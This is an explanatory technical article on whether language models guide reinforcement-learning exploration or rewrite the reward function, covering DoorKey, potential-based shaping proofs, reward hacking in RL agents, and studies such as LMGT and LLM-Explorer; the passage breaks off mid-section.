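# Language models in reinforcement learning: guiding exploration versus writing the reward function

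## Rewards, exploration and the two places a language model can help

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a simulated robot or a small grid of rooms. After each action, the environment returns a new situation and a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward in future. This works well when rewards are frequent but badly when the only reward comes after a long chain of correct steps, because an agent that starts by acting at random may never complete the chain.

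Large language models learn from text much of the everyday knowledge that such an agent lacks, and researchers have looked for ways to pass it on. A language model can suggest what the agent should try. It can also help define what counts as success, for instance by writing the code that computes the reward. Descriptions of the two methods often sound alike, but a mistake by the language model does different damage in each case. Explaining why requires a few terms.

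### The quantity that training maximises

At each time step the environment is in some state $s$, and the agent chooses an action $a$. The rule by which it chooses is its policy, written $\pi$, which gives a probability to every action in every state. The environment then moves to a new state and emits a reward $r_t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than early ones. The discounted sum of all the rewards in one run is the return, and the objective is the return that a policy earns on average:

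$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the randomness in both the environment and the policy. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used $\gamma = 0.99$ in its grid-world experiments, so a reward of 1 arriving after 50 steps added about 0.61 to the return.

The formula is the same wherever $r_t$ comes from. The environment usually has its own reward, called the task reward here, which represents what the designer wants. But the algorithm works to increase the sum of all the rewards the agent receives. If someone adds a second reward to the task reward, the agent trains on the total, which changes the objective even if nobody meant to change it.

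### DoorKey-8×8

DoorKey is a small example of such a task. It belongs to MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds for testing learning algorithms. A wall with a locked door divides the grid into two rooms. The agent starts in one room, which also contains a key. It has to fetch the key, open the door and walk to a green goal square in the other room. In the 8×8 version, the grid is eight tiles wide and eight tiles high.

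*Door Key*, the Farama Foundation's documentation page for the task, lists seven actions, of which five are useful: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, and toggle, which opens the door. The agent sees a seven-by-seven patch of tiles, each encoded as three numbers for the kind of object, its colour and its state. A key is encoded as 5 and a door as 4, and these numbers don't indicate any connection between the two objects.

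An episode, meaning one attempt from start to finish, ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time. Reaching the goal pays

$$1 - 0.9 \times \frac{\text{steps taken}}{\text{steps allowed}}$$

so that an agent which uses half of its time earns 0.55. Everything else pays zero. An agent that picks up the key, opens the door and runs out of time one tile short of the goal earns exactly what it would have earned by spinning on the spot.

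### Why a sparse reward stops learning

Researchers call a reward like this one sparse. Learning algorithms of this kind make an action more likely if it led to better results than other actions did. When every episode returns zero, no action leads to a better result than any other, so the agent does not learn to hold the key rather than ignore it.

Undirected exploration has little chance of finding one long and specific sequence of actions, as Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) point out in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*. With five useful actions, there are about 95 trillion different sequences of 20 steps. Many of these are equivalent (turning left and then right has no net effect), but the number of alternatives still grows combinatorially with the length of the task.

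Wang and colleagues trained agents on the 8×8 grid with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard learning algorithm) for 3,000 episodes, using the task reward alone and ten random seeds. Over the last hundred episodes, the agents reached the goal 2.3% of the time, compared with 99.8% on the 5×5 version, which has the same rules but shorter distances. Longer training on the 8×8 grid raised success to only about 5%. When a human designer added well-tuned rewards for intermediate steps, the same algorithm solved the larger grid in every one of the final episodes. The agent can therefore learn the solution, but it cannot find the task reward often enough to learn from it, at least with this fairly modest amount of training.

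An older remedy is to encourage exploration by adding a bonus, or intrinsic reward, to the task reward when the agent finds something new. Wang and colleagues tried a well-known version, random network distillation, which gives a larger bonus for states that a prediction network has not yet learned to predict. It did not help on DoorKey-8×8, where the best success rate across the three bonus sizes they tested was 0.9%. Because they tested only three sizes, and the smallest did solve the 5×5 grid, the result is little evidence about novelty bonuses in general. Still, it fits Du and colleagues' broader complaint that most of what is new in a large environment is useless for the task, such as the endless novelty of a television showing static.

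People instead try plausible things first, and in a video game they assume that keys open doors. Du and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which human players explored much less effectively when the game's objects had lost their familiar meaning. The DoorKey agent, which sees objects as numbers such as 4 and 5, is always in the same position as those players.

### One piece of knowledge, two uses

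Given a description of a room with a key, a locked door and a goal on the far side, a language model will probably answer that the agent should pick up the key, because its training text mentions many keys and doors. That text may even have covered MiniGrid, since Wang and colleagues could not establish whether the models they used had been trained on descriptions or code of these tasks. The agent still has to learn where the key is in this particular grid and how many turns it takes to get there, which general knowledge of keys does not include.

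Suppose first that the language model only makes suggestions. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a clean formal version. At planning step $h$ the language model receives the task description $\omega$ and the history $\tau_h$ of states and earlier goals, and it produces the next goal in words, after which the agent's policy picks an action in the light of both the state and the goal:

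$$g_h \sim \pi_{\text{LLM}}(\cdot \mid \tau_h, \omega), \qquad a_h \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_h, g_h)$$

In DoorKey, $g_h$ would be "pick up the key". Neither expression contains a reward. If the training reward stays the same, the suggestion is an exploration prior, meaning knowledge that changes what the agent tries, or tries first, without changing how it is rewarded. An agent that follows the suggestion gets to the door sooner and so has a better chance of reaching the goal by chance, but picking up the key still gives no reward in itself.

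Now suppose that the language model writes a reward function instead. Wang and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, a description of the task and asked for a Python function that would compute the reward at every step. One of the functions it wrote for DoorKey-8×8 paid 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door, each once per episode, on top of the task reward. Stripped to its core, the first payment works like this:

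```python
if has_key and not memory["key_paid"]:
    reward = reward + 0.2
    memory["key_paid"] = True
```

This is a written reward, and the learner cannot distinguish the 0.2 from reward that comes from the environment. To calculate the effect on the objective, suppose an agent picks up the key after 10 steps, opens the door after 20 and reaches the goal after 40, with 640 steps allowed and $\gamma = 0.99$, and ignore two smaller terms in the same function.

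| What the agent does in an episode | Return, task reward only | Return, with the written payments |
|---|---|---|
| Never touches the key | 0 | 0 |
| Picks up the key, then wanders until time runs out | 0 | 0.18 |
| Picks up the key, opens the door, reaches the goal | 0.63 | 1.02 |

An agent with an exploration prior receives the rewards in the middle column. These are the same for the first two rows, so however good the suggestions are, the agent learns nothing until it has reached the goal. With a written reward, the agent receives the rewards in the right-hand column and can start learning as soon as it touches the key. This is a real advantage in a task where agents rarely reach the third row by chance. However, the objective now includes a language model's estimate of how much a key is worth, which may be wrong.

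### When the reward and the goal come apart

In the table, the guess does no harm because the complete run still earns the most, but this isn't guaranteed in general. When it doesn't hold, the result is called reward hacking, where the agent earns more of the reward used in training while doing worse at what the designer wanted.

The standard example is the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most players understand that the aim is to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the score comes from hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *faulty reward functions* trained an agent on that score, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon and circled there, hitting the same targets over and over. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, meaning rewards given along the way to make the race easier to learn,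 and says they changed the best policy into one that never finishes the race.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the idea into a definition. Take two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ with objectives $J_1$ and $J_2$, in a fixed environment and with a fixed set of policies. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

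$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

and otherwise it is unhackable. For the boat, $R_1$ is finishing the race, $R_2$ is the score, $\pi$ is circling in the lagoon and $\pi'$ is sailing the course. A change from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ looks like progress by the score and is a disaster by the standard that matters.

A reward can leave something out without being hackable. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the reward covers only the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms scores higher than another on that reward but lower on the true one. If it covers only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, which the owner would prefer.

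That example works because the robot has only eight policies, one for each selection of rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove that once the set includes every policy that can mix its actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them values all policies the same. This is because the objective is a weighted sum of how often the policy collects each reward, with the rewards as the weights. If two such sums use different weights, a slight change in the agent's behaviour can always raise one and lower the other.

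This standard is very demanding, and even the harmless-looking rewards written for DoorKey fail it. Suppose one agent always picks up the key and then wanders, while another completes the whole task in one episode out of ten and otherwise never finds the key. The first earns 0.18 with the written rewards and the second about 0.10, but on the task reward the first earns nothing and the second 0.06. The pair of reward functions is therefore hackable, although the best policy in the table is the same under both.

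Skalse and colleagues say that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked, and that their definition is arguably too strict, partly because it counts strange policies that no learning algorithm is likely to find. A later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), is closer to what a practitioner would worry about. It considers only substitute rewards that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and it counts such a reward as hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy does. If the reference policy is the DoorKey agent that succeeds 2.3% of the time, a written reward counts as hackable only if the policy that maximises it succeeds less often than that.

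### Sorting a system by what it does

An exploration prior adds no new error to the objective, but it does not repair an existing one, so it is not always safe. In the boat race, the faulty reward was the game's own score. A language model that only suggested where to find the most targets would have left that score unchanged and might well have led the agent to the lagoon sooner. This limitation hardly matters in DoorKey, because reaching the goal quickly is almost exactly what the designer wants.

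The wording of a language model's output also doesn't show whether it guides exploration or defines the reward. "Pick up the key" is only a suggestion unless the agent is rewarded for following it. Du and colleagues present ELLM as a way to shape exploration, but it rewards the agent whenever what it has done matches a goal the language model suggested, so the suggestion becomes part of the reward $r_t$. In Eureka, the output clearly goes into the reward, because the language model writes the reward code. For any other system, the reader has to trace the language model's output to where it enters training and check whether it changes what the agent tries or what counts as success.

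## How to tell whether the objective has changed

A language model has changed the agent's objective if, with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the best policy would be different without the model. Knowing where the model's output enters training is not always enough to tell, because some reward bonuses leave the best policy unchanged, while the choice of practice tasks can change it without altering any reward.

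Early in training the two agents will nearly always behave differently, because useful suggestions are meant to change what an agent does. The test is whether that difference would eventually disappear. If it would, the language model has supplied an exploration prior, and its mistakes only slow training. If it would not, the mistakes are part of the objective, and further training makes the agent better at acting on them. The test does not check whether the task reward itself is faulty, like the score in the boat race.

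### Six places where the output can enter

| Where the output enters | Example in DoorKey | Is the best policy the same without the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Action choice during data collection | The model picks some of the agent's moves | Yes, if the agent still tries every action and the algorithm can learn from moves it did not choose |
| Starting values or weights | The agent starts with a high estimate for states in which it holds the key | Yes |
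| Choice of practice tasks | The model picks the grids for training | Only if one policy is best on all of them |
| Added bonus | The agent earns an extra 0.2 for picking up the key | Not in general, but yes for potential-based shaping |
| Replaced reward | The model's code stands in for the goal reward | Not in general |
| Success judge | A model decides whether the agent has opened the door | It depends on what the verdict controls |

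The first row is easiest to see with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action. The estimate, called a Q-value, is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step the algorithm moves the estimate a little way towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The maximum refers to the best next action, whichever action the agent actually takes, so a bad suggestion from a language model does not spoil the estimate. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, list the conditions under which the estimates converge to the right values: the rewards are bounded, the agent experiences every action in every state infinitely often, and its exploration and learning rate shrink to zero. A model that recommends picking up the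 key is compatible with all of this. A model that permanently forbids an action is not, if the best policy needs that action. A penalty for departing from the model's preferred actions is different again, since training maximises it along with the reward.

Starting values pass the test for a similar reason. Grześ (2017) points out in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that Q-learning reaches the optimal values from any initial values. This holds when the values are stored in a table and the learning rate is suitable. Large neural networks have no such guarantee, and their starting weights may well determine which mediocre policy a training run ends up with. The test is designed to leave this out, so a change that keeps the best policy the same can pass and still make training go wrong.

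A language model that picks practice tasks can change the objective without changing the reward, because the objective is an average over starting positions as well as chance events. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) separates methods that add to, replace or redistribute the task reward from methods that leave it alone and act on the policy, the gradient or the distribution of tasks. Picking training grids belongs to the second group. Suppose the task is a large version of DoorKey in which the agent sees only a small part of its room. If the language model picks grids where the key is usually in the left-hand corner, the best policy for that mixture searches the left first. That is a poor habit if keys are equally common on the right in the real task. If the agent could see the whole grid, it could learn the best response to each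 layout separately, and the mixture would no longer affect which policy is best.

When the reward is replaced, nothing guarantees that the new objective matches the old one. Bahrpeyma observes that invariance with respect to the original task is undefined unless an explicit construction relates the new reward to that task. The classification of a success judge depends on how its verdict is used. If the agent earns a reward whenever the judge accepts its work, the judge's errors are errors in the reward. If the verdict only determines which task the agent practises next, the judge affects the mixture of tasks.

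That leaves the added bonus, where the answer depends on the exact formula.

### A small payment for every step

Suppose that somebody wants to keep the DoorKey agent active, and a language model writes a bonus of 0.02 for every step. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the goal pay exactly 1, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and 640 steps allowed. An agent that loiters until time runs out earns

$$0.02 \times \frac{1 - 0.99^{640}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 2.00$$

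while an agent that reaches the goal after 20 steps earns

$$0.99^{20} + 0.02 \times \frac{1 - 0.99^{20}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 0.82 + 0.36 = 1.18$$

Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 but ends the episode, so the agent stops collecting the bonus. The best policy is now to avoid the goal, even though each bonus is much smaller than the goal reward. The break-even bonus is about 0.01 per step, which is $1 - \gamma$ times the goal reward, and it hardly depends on how quickly the agent could have finished. When small repeated rewards outweigh the reward for finishing the task, the problem is called reward flooding.

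One-time bonuses are safer. Discussing the functions their language models wrote, Wang and colleagues say that a one-time milestone bonus avoids repeated accumulation but can still change which path the agent prefers. The 0.2 bonus for picking up the key was sensible in the grid the model wrote it for, but it can reward a detour in another. Suppose the door is already open, the goal is 10 steps ahead of the agent, and the key is 10 steps behind it. Walking straight to the goal earns 0.90. Fetching the useless key first earns 0.18 for the key and 0.74 for reaching the goal at step 30, or 0.92 in total.

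People made the same sort of mistake long before language models wrote rewards. In lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward on the half of each circle that headed towards the goal.

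### Payments that cancel

The bicycle suggests its own remedy, which is to charge the agent for moving away whatever it earned for moving closer. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the paper on which Klassen's slides are based, worked out the exact form. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives a score, called a potential, to every state. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, pay it the bonus

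$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In DoorKey, let $\Phi$ be 0 when the agent has no key and 0.3 when it holds one. Picking up the key gives a shaping reward of $0.99 \times 0.3 - 0 = 0.297$. Dropping it on the next step gives $0 - 0.3 = -0.3$, which becomes $-0.297$ after one step of discounting, so the two moves add up to zero. If the agent keeps the key for a while before dropping it, each step in between gives $0.99 \times 0.3 - 0.3 = -0.003$, and the discounted total is still zero. A plain bonus of 0.2 for every pick-up, without the once-per-episode flag in the function that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote, would not cancel this way. An agent that repeatedly picked up and dropped the key would earn about 10, ten times the reward for finishing.

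The general result is that this kind of bonus, potential-based shaping, never changes which policies are best. The proof takes a few lines. Consider an episode that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_N$, and add up the discounted bonuses:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \left[\gamma^{t+1} \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \gamma^t \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

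Each state between the first and the last contributes $\gamma^t \Phi(s_t)$ twice, once with a plus sign on arrival and once with a minus sign on departure. Only the two ends survive, and mathematicians say that such a sum telescopes. Now set the potential of every terminal state to zero. The whole sum becomes $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever path the agent took. (In a task that never ends, $\gamma^N \Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to nothing as $N$ grows, provided that the potentials are bounded.) Averaging over episodes gives

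$$J_{\text{shaped}}(\pi) = J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)]$$

The policy does not affect where the episode starts, so the last term is the same for every policy. Shaping therefore changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. By the same argument, starting from any state $s$ and any first action $a$, the optimal Q-values fall by $\Phi(s)$. Since that amount does not depend on $a$, the best action in each state is also unchanged.

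Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, not just the best one, so a task reward and its shaped version form an unhackable pair even by the strict definition of Skalse and colleagues. This holds for any potential, so the best policy would stay the best even if a language model assigned the potentials at random or got them backwards. In the grid with the open door, a potential of 0.2 for holding the key leaves the direct route at 0.90 and lowers the detour to 0.74.

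Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward, except rescaling it by a positive factor, may lead to a worse policy in some environment. A written reward without this form may still be harmless in a particular task, but somebody has to show that from the task's details.

### Where the episode stops

The proof requires the potential to be zero in terminal states, a condition that is easy to forget. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings, where the first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the second gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000. If the agent reaches either ending from a state of potential zero, the bonus brings the total for the first to $100 + 10\gamma$ and for the second to $1000\gamma$, so the agent prefers the second whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99. This happens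 because the term left over from the telescoping sum, $\gamma^N \Phi(s_N)$, depends on where the agent finishes, which depends on its policy.

Time limits cause the same problem, because they can stop an episode in any state. Suppose the DoorKey agent picks up the key and still holds it when time runs out after 640 steps. The leftover is $0.99^{640} \times 0.3$, or about 0.0005, which is negligible. With a limit of 50 steps it would be 0.18, as much as the agent earned for the same behaviour under the written payments. The leftover shrinks only because of discounting, so in a task without discounting the full 0.3 would remain.

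Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends, even if that state keeps its ordinary potential when the agent passes through it in another episode. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) instead treats the time limit in its grid-world experiments as an interruption and keeps the ordinary potential there. With 324 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, this left an error of at most 4% of the largest potential. This approach suits algorithms that, at a time limit, estimate the reward the agent would have gone on to receive, but an algorithm that treats the time limit as a real ending needs the potential set to zero.

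In a task that rewards only reaching the goal, setting the final potential to zero gives every finite path that misses the goal the same return, as *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes. In DoorKey, an agent that fetches the key and then wanders ends with a total of zero, as does one that spins on the spot. An algorithm that compared only the totals for whole episodes would learn nothing from the bonus. The benefit has to come from timing, since the agent receives the 0.297 as soon as it has the key and the deductions come later.

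### Potentials that change during training

A language model might revise its potentials as training goes on, for instance after reading a summary of the agent's recent failures. Ng, Harada and Russell assumed a fixed potential. Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to changing ones, on the condition that the bonus uses the potential of each state at the time the agent was there:

$$F = \gamma \Phi(s', t') - \Phi(s, t)$$

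Here $t$ is when the agent arrived in $s$, and $t'$ is when it arrived in $s'$. The sum still telescopes, because the potential added when the agent arrives in a state is the same value subtracted when it leaves.

The guarantee fails if the program computes both potentials with the newest version of $\Phi$, which is the obvious way to implement this. Suppose the language model raises the potential for holding the key from 0.3 to 0.5 while the agent has it in hand. The agent earned 0.297 for picking up the key under the old potential and loses 0.5 for dropping it under the new one. If it drops the key two steps after picking it up, its net loss after discounting is 0.198. With Devlin and Kudenko's formula, the agent receives a reward of $0.99 \times 0.5 - 0.3 = 0.195$ on the step when the revision takes effect, and the total is zero again.

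The potential never has to converge. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with potentials that kept changing at random throughout training. However, a constantly changing bonus makes learning harder for practical algorithms. Bahrpeyma lists the relation between how fast the signal changes and how stably the agent learns as an open question in the field.

### Shaping as a first guess

A bonus that cancels out can still help because it has the same effect as giving the agent better starting values, as Wiewiora (2003) showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*.

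Take two Q-learners. The shaped learner receives the bonus. The unshaped learner receives no bonus, but each of its starting values is higher by $\Phi(s)$, the potential of the state in question. Feed both the same sequence of experiences, and write $Q$ for the shaped learner's current values. As long as the gap between the two is intact, the unshaped learner's values are $Q + \Phi$, and the next error that it corrects is

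$$r + \gamma \max_{a'}\left[Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\right] - \left[Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\right]$$

The term $\Phi(s')$ is the same for every $a'$, so it can come out of the maximum. Rearranging gives

$$\left[r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\right] + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

which is the error that the shaped learner corrects, bonus included. The two learners adjust their values by the same amount, so the gap is still $\Phi(s)$ after this step and, by induction, after every later one. It is also the same for all the actions in a state. Most common rules for choosing actions look only at differences between actions. Both learners therefore choose each action with the same probability.

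In DoorKey, the unshaped learner begins by valuing every action at 0.3 when it holds the key and at 0 when it does not. The first time it picks up the key, the value of doing so rises towards 0.297, above the alternatives, so the agent begins to fetch the key on purpose before it has ever seen the goal. Once it has the key, the value of each action that leads nowhere drops slightly below 0.3, so the agent turns to actions it has not tried. If it never found the goal, the optimism would eventually wear off. An exploration prior should behave this way, and here the designer supplied it through the reward. A reward term can therefore guide exploration without changing the objective, except by a constant.

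Wiewiora concluded that for a small table of states, one should set the starting values and leave the reward untouched. Shaping is still useful for neural networks because they have no table to fill in. Wiewiora also notes that when starting values are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach the goal even once. With optimistic values in a deterministic environment, polynomial time is enough. Since potentials act like starting values, a language model that puts them in the wrong places can make the agent too slow to find the best policy in practice, even though it can't change which policy is best.

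It is less certain how much of this carries over to modern algorithms. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for equivalence unrealistically strict, since they require an identical sequence of samples. Devlin and Kudenko proved that the equivalence fails when potentials change during training, because the starting values are set before the change. Algorithms such as PPO train a policy together with a separate network that estimates values. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that for these algorithms, the errors match only if the value network has learned to subtract the potential. Even then, the match is exact only if the software does not rescale rewards during training, and their software did rescale them.

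With potential-based shaping, learning speed also depends on the agent's initial Q-values. If the potential is the true value of each state, $V^*$, every optimal action has a shaped value of zero and every other action a negative one. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) reports that, in grid-world tests, this potential does not give fast learning by itself. If all Q-values start at zero, a correct action looks no better after the agent has tried it than an action it has never tried. Starting slightly below zero solves the problem, because the value of the first correct action the agent tries then rises above the rest.

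### The same best policy, but different learning

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how much the two can differ. Their agents had to cross a 9×9 grid divided by a line of lava with a single opening. Stepping into the lava ended the episode with a reward of zero. All the agents used the same PPO settings and saw only a small patch of the grid. One group received a potential based on straight-line distance to the goal, and another received a potential based on the length of the shortest safe route, which the experimenters computed from the full map. By the theorem, both potentials leave the best policy unchanged, apart from a small error due to the time limit.

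The shortest-route potential made learning faster than the task reward alone, and the straight-line potential gave no detectable benefit. The evidence is moderate, with ten random seeds per condition and at least one comparison only just significant (corrected p = 0.0499). The straight-line potential also caused more than twice as many deaths in lava early in training. Setting the potential to zero at terminal states, including lava, helps explain this. The potentials ran from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, so halfway along the route a step into the lava earned the agent a reward of about +0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about +0.12. Stepping into the lava gains nothing over a whole episode, but a nearly random agent learns from single steps before it has learned what they lead to.

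In a third condition, the agents received a bonus for every step that brought them closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away, as in the bicycle experiment. None of the 20 runs learned the task. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring tiles yielded a discounted reward of about 2.0, more than the agents could get from the goal itself.

Proper shaping did not always work either. In a similar grid with a wall in place of the lava, some agents with a narrower view and the shortest-route potential got stuck in loops and never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected negative potentials, which give a small reward for standing still because $\gamma\Phi - \Phi$ is positive when $\Phi$ is below zero. They shifted the potentials so that standing still was penalized, but the loops remained, so the reward for standing still cannot be the whole explanation.

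### LMGT, a bonus described as guidance

LMGT, short for Language Model Guided reward Tuning, is a good case on which to try the test. Deng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Guidance for Reinforcement Learning Tasks Based on Large Language Models*, present it as a way to guide exploration and to balance it against exploiting what the agent already knows. At each step the language model receives the state and the agent's action and returns a score $\delta r$, which in simple tasks is +1 for approval, 0 for neutral and −1 for disapproval. The algorithm then sets

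$$r \leftarrow r + \delta r$$

and stores the new $r$ in the memory from which the agent learns. By its mechanism, LMGT is an added bonus.

Deng and colleagues defend the description by saying that shifting the reward is equivalent to changing the initial Q-values. That is true of a constant shift in a task that never ends. Adding $c$ to every reward raises every true Q-value by $c/(1-\gamma)$, so the choice between actions stays the same and only the height of the initial Q-values relative to the true ones changes. Such a shift is potential-based shaping with the potential $-c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state.

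A constant shift in the reward is no longer harmless once episodes can end. The 0.02 per step in the loitering example was such a shift, with a potential of −2 everywhere. To satisfy the theorem, the potential would have to rise to zero at the goal, and the final step would have to add 2 to the reward to make up for all the later rewards the agent gives up by finishing. LMGT's formula doesn't include this final addition.

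LMGT's shifts are not constant either, since they depend on the state and the action. Suppose the language model scores picking up the key as +1. If it scores dropping the key as 0, an agent that repeats the two moves earns about 50. If it scores dropping as −1, the loop still earns about 0.50, because the penalty comes one step after the reward and is discounted slightly more. The method does not ensure that these scores cancel. LMGT therefore changes the objective, and whether it also changes the best policy depends on the language model's scores.

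The published results are still good, and Deng and colleagues measured them with the environment's own reward, which is the right way to evaluate a method that alters the training reward. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, LMGT scored about 12,400 by the end of training, compared with about 9,000 for an established novelty-bonus method. Across 42 comparisons on two small control tasks, Cart Pole and Pendulum, it did better than the unmodified algorithm in 36 and worse in four. But Cart Pole rewards the agent for every step that it keeps a pole upright, and Pendulum runs for a fixed time. Neither has a reward that ends the episode and that the agent might forgo by loitering, so these results are little evidence of how LMGT would do in DoorKey.

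A designer who wants the guidance without changing the objective could ask the language model to score states instead of actions and use those scores as potentials. Another option is to shrink the bonus to zero before training ends, so that the agent finishes on the task reward alone. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an algorithm by Behboudian and colleagues that does this. They also showed that an earlier recipe for converting arbitrary bonuses into potentials could change the best policy, so even a method with "potential" in its name needs checking.

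## Guiding exploration while leaving the reward alone

An agent learns only from the experience it collects, so a language model can have a large effect on training without changing the reward. The procedures below differ in how strictly they make the agent follow the model's advice, and each needs a way for the agent to recover from bad advice. The table lists them from least to most strict.

| Procedure | What the model controls | What keeps bad advice from being permanent |
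|---|---|---|
| Action mixing | Some of the agent's moves during data collection | Every action keeps some probability, or the share of suggested moves shrinks |
| Starting values | The agent's first estimates | Experience overwrites the estimates |
| Archive selection | The saved state from which the agent explores next | Every saved state keeps some chance of selection |
| Regularisation | The action probabilities that training favours | Only a penalty that fades to zero |
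| Restricted choice | The actions that the agent considers at all | Only fresh proposals, if the model ever makes the right one |

### Mixing suggestions into the agent's moves

The behaviour policy is the rule that picks actions while the agent collects data, and it may differ from the policy the agent is learning. In Q-learning, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, and with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it takes a random one. A language model can supply the probabilities for the random moves:

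$$b(a \mid s) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{1}\left[a = \arg\max_{a'} Q(s,a')\right] + \varepsilon\, p_{\text{LM}}(a \mid s)$$

Here $b$ is the behaviour policy and $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the model's distribution over actions. Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn from moves it did not choose, so it needs no correction for the advice. The adviser need not be a language model itself. In one test, Du and colleagues used a frozen policy from ELLM pretraining to supply a new agent's exploratory moves.

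A language model's advice can greatly change how many attempts an agent needs. In DoorKey, a random agent has about one chance in 95 trillion of producing a given sequence of 20 moves. The chance rises to about one in a million if the model gives each correct move a probability of 0.5, and falls to about one in $10^{26}$ if it gives each only 0.05. Every action still has some probability, so with unlimited time the agent would find the goal in all three cases, but in the last case it never will in practice. Running half of the episodes without advice protects against this, because bad advice can then only roughly double the number of samples needed.

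*LLM-Explorer* (Hao, Song and colleagues, 2025) guides exploration this way in Atari games and simulated robots. After each episode, a language model takes a description of the task, the total score and a sample of 100 of the agent's actions, and summarizes how learning is going. A second language model turns the summary into a probability for each action, and the agent draws its exploratory moves from these probabilities in the next episode. For robots with continuous movements, the model shifts the average of the random noise that the algorithm adds to each movement. The prompts list points and penalties, but these go only to the language models. LLM-Explorer is therefore an exploration prior, because the agent trains on the environment's own reward.

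Neither model receives the game screen as input, and the system must use one set of probabilities for a whole episode. In DoorKey, such a system could raise the probability of moving forward, but it could not raise the probability of picking up the key only when the agent faces it.

Across 15 Atari games with three random seeds each, LLM-Explorer raised the average score by 37%, from 14.3 to 19.6, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is an average human player. About two thirds of that gain came from one game, Freeway, where the score rose from 17.8 to 69.7. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and the agent can only move up, move down or wait. Uniformly random moves cancel out and leave the chicken near the start, but choosing "up" more often gets it across. Without Freeway, the average score rose by about 14%, as did the median score over all 15 games. Scores fell slightly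 in two games, Qbert and Seaquest.

The agents probably learned less than these results suggest. The exploration rate $\varepsilon$ starts at 1 and takes about 230,000 steps to shrink to its floor of 0.1, but the shortest runs ended after 100,000 steps, when $\varepsilon$ was still 0.37. If the agents were still exploring in the episodes that Hao and colleagues scored, part of the improvement came directly from the model's suggested moves. Hao and colleagues also chose games on which the unaided algorithm already learns stably, so we can conclude little from the results about sparse-reward tasks such as DoorKey. The larger GPT-4o did worse as an adviser than GPT-4o mini on all three games where they compared the two, perhaps because it concentrated too much probability on particular actions.

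### Changing the instruction instead of the move

Small random changes to a robot's usual movements rarely add up to a different strategy. In *Prompt Driven Exploration*, Jiang, Marangola and colleagues (2026) worked with robot policies that take a written instruction along with the camera image, so rewording the instruction can change the whole attempt. One such policy picked up a mug and stalled when told to "close the microwave", probably because its earlier training included putting a mug in a microwave. With the same weights, it sometimes closed the door when told to "push on the microwave door until it shuts".

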